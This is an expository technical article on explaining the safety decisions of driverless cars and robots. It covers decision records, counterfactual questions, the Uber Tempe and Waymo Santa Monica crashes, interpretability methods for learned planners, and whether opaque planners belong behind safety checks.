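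The paper then describes a classifier trained to predict, at the start of an encounter, whether the car's judgement of the person is likely to be reliable. The car uses the belief-space filter only if the classifier predicts that it is. Otherwise it hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter. With this restriction, failures fell to 107 in 20,000 trials, and the safety rate that the method could certify rose from 97.34% to 99.21%. The car had still misjudged the person in 101 of those failures. These figures apply to one simulated scenario and one fixed strategy for the person crossing.

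The probabilities also have to add up to one, even if every hypothesis is wrong. If the robot in the West Hollywood collision had used a filter whose only hypotheses were "pedestrian" and "Segway rider", it would have had to treat Mark Chaney on his mobility scooter as one or the other. It might have assigned a high probability to "pedestrian", and its records would then have shown very little doubt about that classification.

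## Recording a decision and answering questions about it afterwards

An engineer can rerun a filter without the Segway hypothesis only if the car saved the filter's inputs. Replaying a world model or checking a path against its error bounds also requires saved data. A company can keep such data in a decision record, which holds the robot's state, the proposed action, the active constraints and the executed action at one moment.

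### What to store

For the rejected path in the plaza example, a full record might look like this (the additional details are also invented):

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Step 4 of 10, on a clock that all components share | Put events in order |
| Software version | Planner 8.2, filter 3.1, map of 4 May | Rerun the same decision |
| Perceived objects | Pedestrian 3, 2.4 m ahead, tracked for 1.8 s | Look for sensing errors |
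| Forecasts | Pedestrian 3's position one second ahead | Compare them with where the person went |
| Calibration set | 1,999 recordings of people walking, made in March | Check whether the bound suited this person |
| Thresholds | 0.50 m minimum, 5% tolerance over ten steps, rank 1,990 | Separate the company's choices from the robot's measurements |
| Proposed action | Continue at 1.2 m/s and pass at 1.00 m | Find out what the filter rejected |
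| Active constraints | Distance to pedestrian 3, 1.00 m against 1.12 m | Identify the ground for the override |
| Source of the command | Safety filter | Rule out the planner, a remote operator or a fault |
| Executed action | Brake command and measured deceleration | Check that the brakes worked |

A log of motor commands contains only what the robot did, so the action the planner proposed is easily lost. If the planner compared several paths, the record should include the ones it rejected and how it scored them. A project page from the University of York suggests that a car's observations and the road rules it acted on could serve as evidence after a crash, so a driverless car's record should probably include those rules too.

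"Software version" has to cover the parameters of every trained network, the map and the settings, and the company has to keep each version in working order. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Waymo had already issued a software recall for the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. Unless each car's record includes its software version, nobody can tell whether the fix failed or a particular car never received it.

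The record needs extra fields for learned and adaptive filters. For a filter like UNISafe, these are the latent state, the classifier's output, the disagreement between the networks and any random seed. If the error bound changes as the robot moves, the record also needs the current bound and the misses that produced it.

Saving a record at every step, including those without an intervention, takes fairly little storage. Suppose a robot forecasts seven positions for each of 20 people and stores a latent state of 1,536 numbers. At four bytes per number, each step takes about 7 kilobytes, and a ten-hour day at ten steps a second takes roughly 2.6 gigabytes. Raw video from several cameras takes far more space and shows passers-by, so a company may reasonably keep only the footage from around notable events.

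The company usually holds the only copy of the records and could alter it after a crash. To guard against this, it could send a short digital fingerprint of each hour's records to an outside body. Investigators could then detect any later change, and the outside body would never see the data.

### "Why", "why not" and "what if"

Once the records exist, software can use them to answer questions on the spot. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, designed a system for robots that share a building site with workers. At each time step $t$, the robot stores

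$$S_t=\langle H_t,R_t,E_t,P\rangle, \qquad D_t=\{S_t,u_t,C_t\}$$

The state $S_t$ describes the human ($H_t$), the robot ($R_t$), the surroundings ($E_t$) and the safety parameters $P$, such as a minimum distance. The decision record $D_t$ adds the behaviour $u_t$ and the set $C_t$ of active constraints. If $C_t$ is empty, the robot continues its task. Otherwise a safety controller selects a safer behaviour, using a fixed priority order if several constraints are active.

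The system recognises three types of question:

- "Why did you stop?" is a causal question. The software looks up the constraint in $C_t$ that triggered the stop.
- "Why didn't you continue lifting?" is a contrastive question, which asks why the robot did one thing and not another. The software checks which safety parameter the alternative would have violated.
- "What if I step back?" is a counterfactual question. The software builds a changed state $S'_t$, works out the constraints again and reports whether another behaviour becomes possible.

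In the main example, a mobile robot carrying a steel beam pauses when a forklift crosses its field of view. A worker asks why, and the robot answers that its visibility confidence fell below the required threshold because something was blocking its view. The worker asks whether it was the forklift and offers to guide the robot past. The robot replies that it can switch to following the worker manually if the worker stays within a metre of its right side. In a second example, the robot slows down because its confidence is 0.52, below the threshold of 0.60, and it gives low visibility as the reason.

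These answers come from the same rules that control the robot, which gives them an advantage over an explanation made up afterwards. The safety parameters also stay fixed during the conversation, so a worker cannot reduce the robot's safety distance by talking to it. A regulator might still want to ask whether the robot would have stopped under a different limit, and an engineer could answer that offline from the same record.

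The published design uses the symbol $u_t$ both for the action that the task plan proposes and for the behaviour that the safety controller selects, but the record has only one place for it. After an override, the record may contain the pause but not what the robot was about to do. The rules also don't quite match the examples, since a visibility of 0.52 leads to a slowdown in the text but to a pause under the listed rules. Those rules make the visibility constraint depend only on the surroundings, so it is unclear how a worker standing nearby would remove it.

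A stop can also have two causes, each enough on its own. Suppose a worker stands 1.2 metres away, inside the 1.5-metre limit that Xu and colleagues use as an example, while visibility is 0.52. Distance has the higher priority, so the robot stops and gives distance as the reason. The worker steps back to 1.8 metres, but the robot still doesn't move because visibility is too low. The robot's first answer was true but wrongly implied that stepping back would be enough. Listing every active constraint would have been better.

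Xu and colleagues demonstrate the design with hand-written rules and a simulated sequence of events. They did not test whether workers understood the answers or acted more safely as a result. The system has no model of uncertainty, so it treats 0.52 as an exact measurement. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.62, the robot would still give the same confident reason. The "what if" calculation checks a changed version of one moment and does not predict what will happen next. By the time the worker has moved, the forklift may have moved as well.

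### Questions about a whole plan

A person who asks why a robot waited usually has an alternative in mind, such as going around, and wants to know what was wrong with it. Researchers in automated planning have studied these contrastive questions for years, mostly with planners that use explicit models of actions and goals. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) handles such questions for systems that, like robots, combine discrete choices with continuous motion. It turns the alternative into a new planning problem.

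In this method, the software adds a condition to the planner's model so that any valid plan must do what the person suggested, runs the planner again, and compares the new plan with the original. Suppose a delivery robot waits for a crowd to clear and arrives after 70 seconds, and a customer asks why it didn't go around. The engineer forbids waiting, and the planner finds a route that crosses the road twice and takes 95 seconds. The explanation is that going around would have taken 25 seconds longer. If the new route had taken only 60 seconds, the customer would have found a fault in the planner.

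Sarwar covers questions such as why the plan contains one action and not another, why an action comes early or late, and why the plan isn't shorter. Sometimes the planner finds no plan that satisfies the new condition. This does not prove that none exists, because no algorithm can settle every planning problem of this type. Sarwar therefore uses a bounded form of reachability analysis to try to prove that the alternative is impossible.

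People may also ask a question because their beliefs about the world differ from the robot's model. Model reconciliation, which Xu and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Chakraborti and others, treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the world. The software compares the robot's model with what the person appears to believe and looks for a small set of facts that would make the robot's behaviour make sense to them.

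Sarwar applies this to tasks that have no solution. The method looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. Suppose a customer wants a delivery within 20 minutes, the route is 2 kilometres long and the robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second. The robot can cover only 1.8 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the three constraints conflict. A customer who thinks the robot can do 2 metres per second only needs to be told its actual top speed. Another customer may know the speed but think the robot can cut through a park, and would need to be told that the park is closed. The difficulty in practice is finding out what each customer believes.

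### When the planner or the filter is learned

All of these methods are harder to use when neural networks replace explicit rules. Sarwar's method adds a condition to the planner's model, but an end-to-end driving network has no list of conditions to add to. An engineer can block one of the network's outputs and see what comes next, but the network may then produce a movement that it would never produce in normal operation. Model reconciliation relies on facts that a person could be missing, and a network's parameters are not such facts.

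An engineer can still use a learned filter to answer some "why not" questions, because the filter can evaluate an action from any source. The engineer gives it the stored state and the alternative action, then reads the result. With a world-model filter, the engineer may also need a replay to find out which type of reason explains the result.

Counterfactual questions are even harder to answer when the planner works from camera images. Xu and colleagues can move a worker from 1.2 to 1.8 metres by changing a number. A camera-based planner needs a new image, with the worker smaller, the shadow moved and whatever stood behind the worker now visible. If the edit looks unnatural, the image is out of distribution, and the robot may respond to its flaws rather than to the worker's position. The engineer would then wrongly attribute the response to distance.

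Rerunning a decision with exactly the same inputs can also fail to reproduce the original action. Many learned systems use random numbers, and differences between computer chips can slightly change a network's output. If two actions scored almost equally, such a difference could reverse the choice. Before changing anything, an engineer should rerun the original inputs and confirm that they produce the original action.

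### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had done from Uber's logs:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
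|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but she was partly in the car's lane |
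| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier recorded positions, which Uber called her tracking history. Without them, it treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

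At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency because avoiding the collision would take harder braking than its normal limits allowed. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay action suppression and had added it because it worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, a collision was still unavoidable within the limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Its designers had not permitted it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

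The published figures allow us to estimate how much each failure mattered. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to about 35. The car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph within the limits, and it was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. A correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop. These estimates ignore delays in the braking system, but they suggest that the discarded history did more harm than the one-second delay.

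The timeline also shows why a recorder should be running before an emergency begins. A log that started when the software detected the emergency would have covered only the last 1.2 seconds and missed nearly all the changes in classification.

Investigators could not have explained the crash from the logs alone. The logs recorded the software's repeated prediction that the woman would stay still, but investigators also had to learn that the software's design made it drop an object's history whenever the object's classification changed. Uber supplied a large set of data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. The investigators found that the car's movements in Uber's data matched those in Volvo's factory-fitted recorders. They could not use Volvo's recorders to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman, so they depended on Uber, the company under investigation,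 for that information.

Even with all this data, a communication delay kept the NTSB from determining whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The order of events made no practical difference in this crash, but in another it could show who was in control. A record therefore needs separate times for the plan, the command and the car's response.

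Uber and Volvo also made counterfactual claims about the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's history after a change of classification, but it also had other changes, so the test can't show which one helped. Volvo simulated its emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off whenever its own software was driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

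The explanation also had to cover facts that would not appear in the planner's decision record. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and rarely checking on the remaining one.

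### Waymo's collision in Santa Monica

An explanation is much harder to judge when the company's data are not public, as a more recent case shows. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone.

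Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

This is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened with a different driver. If true, it matters a great deal, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the statement omits the model's name and its inputs, and the NTSB's preliminary account includes no impact speed.

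The description fits a model that Waymo calls NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested it on reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the modelled driver prevented 10. The modelled driver is a demanding standard in that it is always attentive, which the paper acknowledges no real driver is.

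In another respect the standard is much easier to beat. The modelled human starts with the Waymo vehicle's speed and position from before the conflict, because Scanlon and colleagues wanted to compare only the emergency response. If Waymo used this model for Santa Monica, its simulated human was also driving at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. The comparison would show whether the vehicle or the modelled human brakes better from 17 mph, but not whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

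A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a car brakes steadily at a rate $a$ from speed $v_0$ over a distance $d$, its speed on impact is given by

$$v_{\text{hit}}^2=v_0^2-2ad$$

With Waymo's figures, $2ad=17^2-6^2=253$ in units of mph squared. Starting from 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, $v_0^2$ is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. The same is true of any starting speed below about 15.9 mph. The calculation doesn't account for a slower car arriving a little later, when she would have been somewhere else.

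NHTSA's notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's published reply shows that the agency also asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken a different route. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he makes a similar argument about companies that call crashes unavoidable.

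The braking part of the claim is also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, an assumed figure for a hard stop, the human hits the girl at 14 mph rather than 6 mph because they start braking about 0.26 seconds later. If the modelled human reacted 0.15 seconds sooner, the impact speed would fall to about 10 mph.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment from which to time such a reaction. A driver might react when the girl's head appears above a bonnet, when she steps into the lane, or earlier, when a car door opens. Waymo's approach starts timing when events begin to contradict what the driver expected, so someone has to decide what an attentive driver expects outside a school at drop-off time.

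In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a newer model called ReD, which it says can also simulate how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. That could address NHTSA's question better than NIEON can. But Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested the model only on conflicts between two vehicles. The model needs further work, they write, to represent how drivers perceive a pedestrian stepping into the street and how they reason about people hidden behind obstacles, and both situations arose in Santa Monica.

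Their results also show how much a modelled driver depends on its settings. In one scenario, where an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane, the modelled human crashed in 82.3% of simulations. When the model could evaluate ten times as many possible manoeuvres, the figure fell to 51.6%. The researchers had a good reason for the lower setting, since it matched the behaviour of people in a driving simulator. If a company reports only the final figure, outsiders cannot judge such choices. Waymo has released research code for ReD under a non-commercial licence, which should make this kind of check easier in future.

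To check the 14-mph claim, an outsider would need several things that Waymo has not published with it:

- the positions and speeds of the car and the girl, on a shared clock, from well before she appeared
- video and measurements of the parked and queuing cars, to work out when a human driver could first have seen her
- the name, version and settings of the model, including when its reaction began and how hard it braked
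- the range of results, since real drivers vary and a single figure hides how many would have stopped in time
- the same simulation at lower approach speeds
- the car's decision records for the approach, including any slower speed that its planner considered

Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, also told Axios that Waymo should share the video, including what the child was doing before she came out from behind the car. The official accounts differ on where she came from. NHTSA says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB places her between two cars in a queue. This affects when a driver could have seen her and whether a stationary line of cars should have been a warning. The NTSB has footage from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car, so on this point at least, its investigators don't have to rely on Waymo's data alone.

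## Obtaining an explanation from the learned planner itself

Even a complete set of decision records from Santa Monica might not explain why the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph past a school. If the onboard safety layer never objected to that speed, the records would contain the planner's proposal but not what led to it. The West Hollywood collision leaves a similar gap, because the company explained only the fail-safe stop. To fill these gaps, somebody has to explain the planner, and engineers have four main ways to try:

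| Approach | What it needs | What it yields | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer aims from behaviour | Recordings, a map and a list of possible aims | The listed aim that best fits a movement | The real reason may not be on the list |
| Record which component decided | A suitable structure, built in from the start | The check or score that settled the choice | Each planner's own reasons stay unknown |
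| Inspect the network's internals | Full access to the network | Internal features that change the action | People may misname a feature or miss others that do the same job |
| Read the planner's written reasoning | A model that outputs text | A reason in plain language | The text may have no influence on the action |

### Inferring aims from behaviour

A post-hoc explanation uses only recordings of what the vehicle did, so it works for any planner and would work just as well for a human driver. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 830 driving scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. Each scene lasts about twenty seconds, with two observations per second.

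The software reduces each observation to a state described by eleven labels, such as the car's speed (stopped, slow, medium or high) and whether a pedestrian or a crosswalk is ahead. It also turns the car's speed, acceleration and steering into named actions, such as braking or turning left. It then counts how often each action followed each state, and which state came next. The result is a policy graph, a network of states linked by actions and their probabilities.

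The researchers then write a list of aims that the vehicle might have, which they call desires. For each desire $d$ they specify a set of states $S_d$ in which the vehicle could fulfil it and a set of actions $A_d$ that would do so. To let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk, for example, the car has to be moving with a pedestrian and a crosswalk ahead, and it has to brake or stop. The strength of an intention in state $s$ is

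$$I_d(s)=\Pr\big(\text{the vehicle reaches a state in } S_d \text{ and takes an action in } A_d \text{ there}\mid s\big)$$

If this probability is at least 0.5, the method attributes the intention to the vehicle. In a hypothetical example, 70% of the recorded journeys through some state go on to meet a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the car brakes in 90% of those encounters. The probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the method concludes that the car intends to let a pedestrian cross, even if no pedestrian is in sight yet. The probability depends on both how the car tends to behave and what tends to happen on that kind of street.

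Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and the car then fulfilled the attributed intentions with a probability of 92.0%. Most of this was ordinary lane keeping. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6% of cases. The recorded driving was therefore fairly regular, but these figures cannot establish that an attributed intention caused any particular movement.

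The method can go wrong. In one scene, the car was changing lanes when another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked. The method's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, because it had a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. Anyone watching would have said the car braked to avoid the other vehicle, but the list of desires did not include that aim. Montese and colleagues recognise the omission and plan to extend the list. In the same scene, the method also placed the start of the lane change too late, because the map lacked part of a lane divider.

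The definitions also need checking before anyone uses them to accuse a company. The method attributed an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, but the definition covers any moment when the car is moving near a stop sign without braking and there is no relevant traffic light. That could include a car that has not started to slow down yet.

A policy graph is probably most useful for finding cases to examine more closely. In the crosswalk example, a regulator could watch recordings of the 16.4% of cases in which the car did not brake as expected.

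### Recording which component decided

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by building a structure that records how it chose each action. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) does this with an arbitration graph, in which several components propose actions and an arbitrator selects one by fixed rules. Mosaic combines a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, with a learned one, FlowDrive*, which also has some hand-designed post-processing.

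At each step, both planners propose a path. A shared verifier forecasts that everyone else will keep moving at their current velocity, and rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds. If both paths fail, the car makes an emergency stop. Otherwise, Mosaic gives each remaining path a score and follows the one with the higher score:

$$S = S_{\text{coll}}\, S_{\text{driv}}\, S_{\text{dir}}\; G_{\text{prog}}\;\frac{5\,S_{\text{prog}}+7\,S_{\text{ttc}}+2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

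All the terms lie between 0 and 1. The first three penalise collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic, and $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still. The fraction is a weighted average of progress, time to a predicted collision (up to three seconds) and comfort.

In an invented case, both paths pass the verifier and the first four terms are 1. The rule-based path scores 0.6 for progress, 1 for time to collision and 1 for comfort, which gives a total of 0.86. The learned planner's path scores 0.9, 0.7 and 1, for a total of 0.81. An engineer could give this explanation:

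> The car followed the rule-based planner's path. The learned planner's path would have made more progress, but it led to a predicted collision after 2.1 seconds, and the rule-based path had none within three seconds.

If the designers had given progress a weight of 10 instead of 5, the learned planner's path would have won, 0.84 to 0.79. The explanation should therefore include the weights, which the company chose.

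Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic on 1,118 simulated scenarios based on real traffic, in which other road users reacted to the car:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner, original version | 25 | 35 |
| Learned planner, original version | 25 | 32 |
| Rule-based planner with shared verifier | 17 | 28 |
| Learned planner with shared verifier | 15 | 23 |
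| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 |
| Full Mosaic | 16 | 17 |

Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each original planner, but choosing between planners did not cause the improvement. Each planner did about as well alone once it had the shared verifier, which checks paths at all speeds and comes with an emergency brake about twice as strong. Choosing between the planners mainly reduced the number of scenarios in which the car scored zero.

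The two paths had equal scores in 52.6% of time steps, and Mosaic then follows the learned planner by default. The accurate explanation for the choice of path in those steps is that the scores were tied and the engineers had chosen a default. Mosaic also treats both planners as black boxes, so its records can show why the learned planner's path was chosen but not why the planner produced it.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, propose two separate safety checks. A decision gate would screen whole plans and reject inappropriate ones, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. An action gate would check motor commands against physical limits. They argue that this separation localises responsibility. It would also help with explanations, because an engineer could tell whether the robot had a bad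 plan or was carrying out a good plan in a dangerous way.

In their main example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. Because the pan is hot, their design increases the distance the robot must keep from the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance, whereas a simple decision gate might reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan. With records from both gates, an engineer could explain that the robot took a detour because of the hot pan and the child.

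This is a proposal without experiments. The decision gate would probably need a large language model or something similar to judge what is appropriate. According to the paper, such a model may share training data with the planner and make the same mistakes. Its rejections could also be as hard to explain as the planner's proposals.

### Looking inside the network

A neural network works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so engineers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list:

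$$x \approx Dz$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $D$ is a dictionary of features, and $z$ gives the strength of each feature, with most strengths at zero. An engineer looks at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "car ahead", but the name is a guess. To find out whether the feature matters, the engineer has to change its strength and see whether the planner chooses a different path.

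Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, looked for explanations inside a planner that uses one front camera. Groups of features matched the route instruction (straight, left or right) in 98.3% of scenes, but the planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, about two thirds of the variation in the features came from the instruction and the car's recent motion alone, and the image played a part in the rest. An explanation that mentions only what the camera saw could therefore miss much of what influenced the planner.

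They also edited the camera images. In one example, changing a green light to red made the planner stop instead of moving forward, and a few features changed sharply. The researchers then strengthened individual features directly, without editing the images. The effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, while chance would give about 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's response to a red light is therefore weak evidence that it makes the car brake. In these tests, the planner's choices never affected what it saw next.

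*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports clearer success in changing a planner's behaviour. They studied GTRS, a planner that scores candidate paths separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. When they switched off three features, its overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The car stayed on the drivable area more often but made less progress. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the planner they explained differed slightly from the original.

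They also found that a "car ahead" feature influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a car close in front often means a junction or a light. If a company said that such a planner had chosen a path because of the light, the real reason might have been partly the car in front. In another planner, iPAD, removing the rear camera's images did not change the features at all, so any explanation of its behaviour that relied on those images would be false.

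Researchers have done similar experiments on vision-language-action models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first framework for steering these models by changing their activations while the robot is running, and demonstrated it in simulation and on a real arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reduces the problem of naming features by specifying them in advance, so researchers can compare what they read from the network with a known correct value.

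A more drastic experiment replaces many activations at once. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot had a different scene and instruction. With the model π0.5, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. With another model, SmolVLA, the figure was only 52.1%, so results from one planner may not apply to another.

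On a real arm, the inserted activations made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with one of 48 for random changes of the same size. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the old position and either picked up the wrong block or closed its hand on nothing. The inserted activations evidently represented a location more than an object. Without them, the robot went to the moved object, so the experiment does not show that it normally ignores where things are.

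The researchers also found that a simple classifier could identify from the activations which type of instruction the robot had received, with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials, so finding information inside a network does not prove that the network used it. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations tested, probably because several features represented the same thing. An investigator therefore can't rule out a cause just because removing one feature changed nothing.

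The faster methods need checking too. An exact test replaces the activations in one layer and reruns the model to measure the change, repeating this for each layer. A common shortcut estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the model's output. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that the shortcut closely matched the exact test for the model GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. An auditor who relies on the shortcut should first compare it with some exact tests on the same planner.

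Written reasoning, such as that of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and a company could log it for every decision without extra analysis. But the text is another output of the network, and the only way to test whether the reasoning affects the action is to change the reasoning and observe whether the action changes.

### Should a safety-critical robot have an opaque planner?

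Since none of these methods reliably reveals why a learned planner proposed an action, some researchers would rather not use opaque planners. Fiazza and Fiorini take this position on surgical robots in *Design for Interpretability*. They argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system without knowing how to assign responsibility for its errors. If engineers can't trace an error to the decision that caused it, they can only compensate for the error's effects, and the original fault may cause trouble elsewhere.

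Fiazza and Fiorini do not think a supervising surgeon solves the problem. People cannot watch a machine attentively for hours, and the surgeon often has no better information than the robot. They would allow black-box components as temporary aids during development, but in the finished robot they favour neural networks restricted to combining parts that people can interpret.

Kim and colleagues, who proposed the two gates, rely on the checks instead. Every plan and command must pass a gate before it reaches the motors, so safety does not depend on any single model being correct. They argue that robots in open-ended environments encounter too many situations for developers to specify and test in advance.

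Mosaic's results provide some support for using a learned planner inside a checked structure. In ten simulated scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians, the rule-based planner scored 54 out of 100, the learned planner 78 and the combination 86. In ten scenarios with heavy traffic, the rule-based planner scored 62, the learned planner 39 and the combination 63. The samples are small, but a developer who dropped the learned planner to make the car easier to explain would have scored worse in the pedestrian scenarios.

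Whether checking an opaque planner's output is enough depends largely on whether the designers can describe the harm in advance. Mosaic's verifier can reject a path that leads to a collision within two seconds, but it would not reject the path of a delivery robot that repeatedly gets in the way of a scooter without touching it. The problem is greater in surgery, where a robot could move smoothly and within its force limits and still cut the wrong tissue. Fiazza and Fiorini's argument is therefore strongest where the decision itself is the main danger. For a sidewalk robot whose main danger is a collision, an opaque planner with a well-tested check seems acceptable if the company keeps full records and admits when it cannot explain a proposal.

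The disagreement is also smaller in practice than in principle. Fiazza and Fiorini want independent checks on conclusions that a robot reaches with data-driven methods, a default behaviour for every error condition that people know in advance, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct decisions. A good checked structure would have all of these. But they would not accept a finished robot whose planner remains a black box.

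### When an earlier override explains a later action

The checks can also make the planner harder to explain, because an override may leave the robot in a situation that the planner's training demonstrations never covered.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* measured the effect on a real robot arm that had to close a drawer with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of 20 trials but hit the obstacle every time. With a filter, it never hit the obstacle but closed the drawer in only 5% of trials. When the model was trained on the same number of demonstrations, but with several ways around an obstacle among them, it closed the drawer in 90% of trials with the same filter. When the demonstrations instead followed varied paths with no obstacle present, it closed the drawer in 75%.

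These success rates fit the idea that the filter had been pushing the arm into unfamiliar positions, although the researchers did not trace the cause of individual movements. An investigator who wants to explain one movement has to trace its cause. Suppose a filter pushes a delivery robot to the right to avoid a pedestrian, and two seconds later the robot turns sharply left into a flower bed. The decision record for the turn would list the planner as the source of the command and show no active constraint, so anyone who looked only at that record would blame the planner.

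The investigator should first examine the last intervention before the turn. Comparing the robot's position and surroundings with the training demonstrations may show whether the robot entered an unfamiliar situation after the override or was already in one. The investigator should then rerun the encounter in a simulator with a different safe correction, such as slowing down without changing course. If the sharp turn disappears, the direction of the original override probably contributed to it. If the robot still turns into the flower bed, the planner may have a fault unrelated to the filter.

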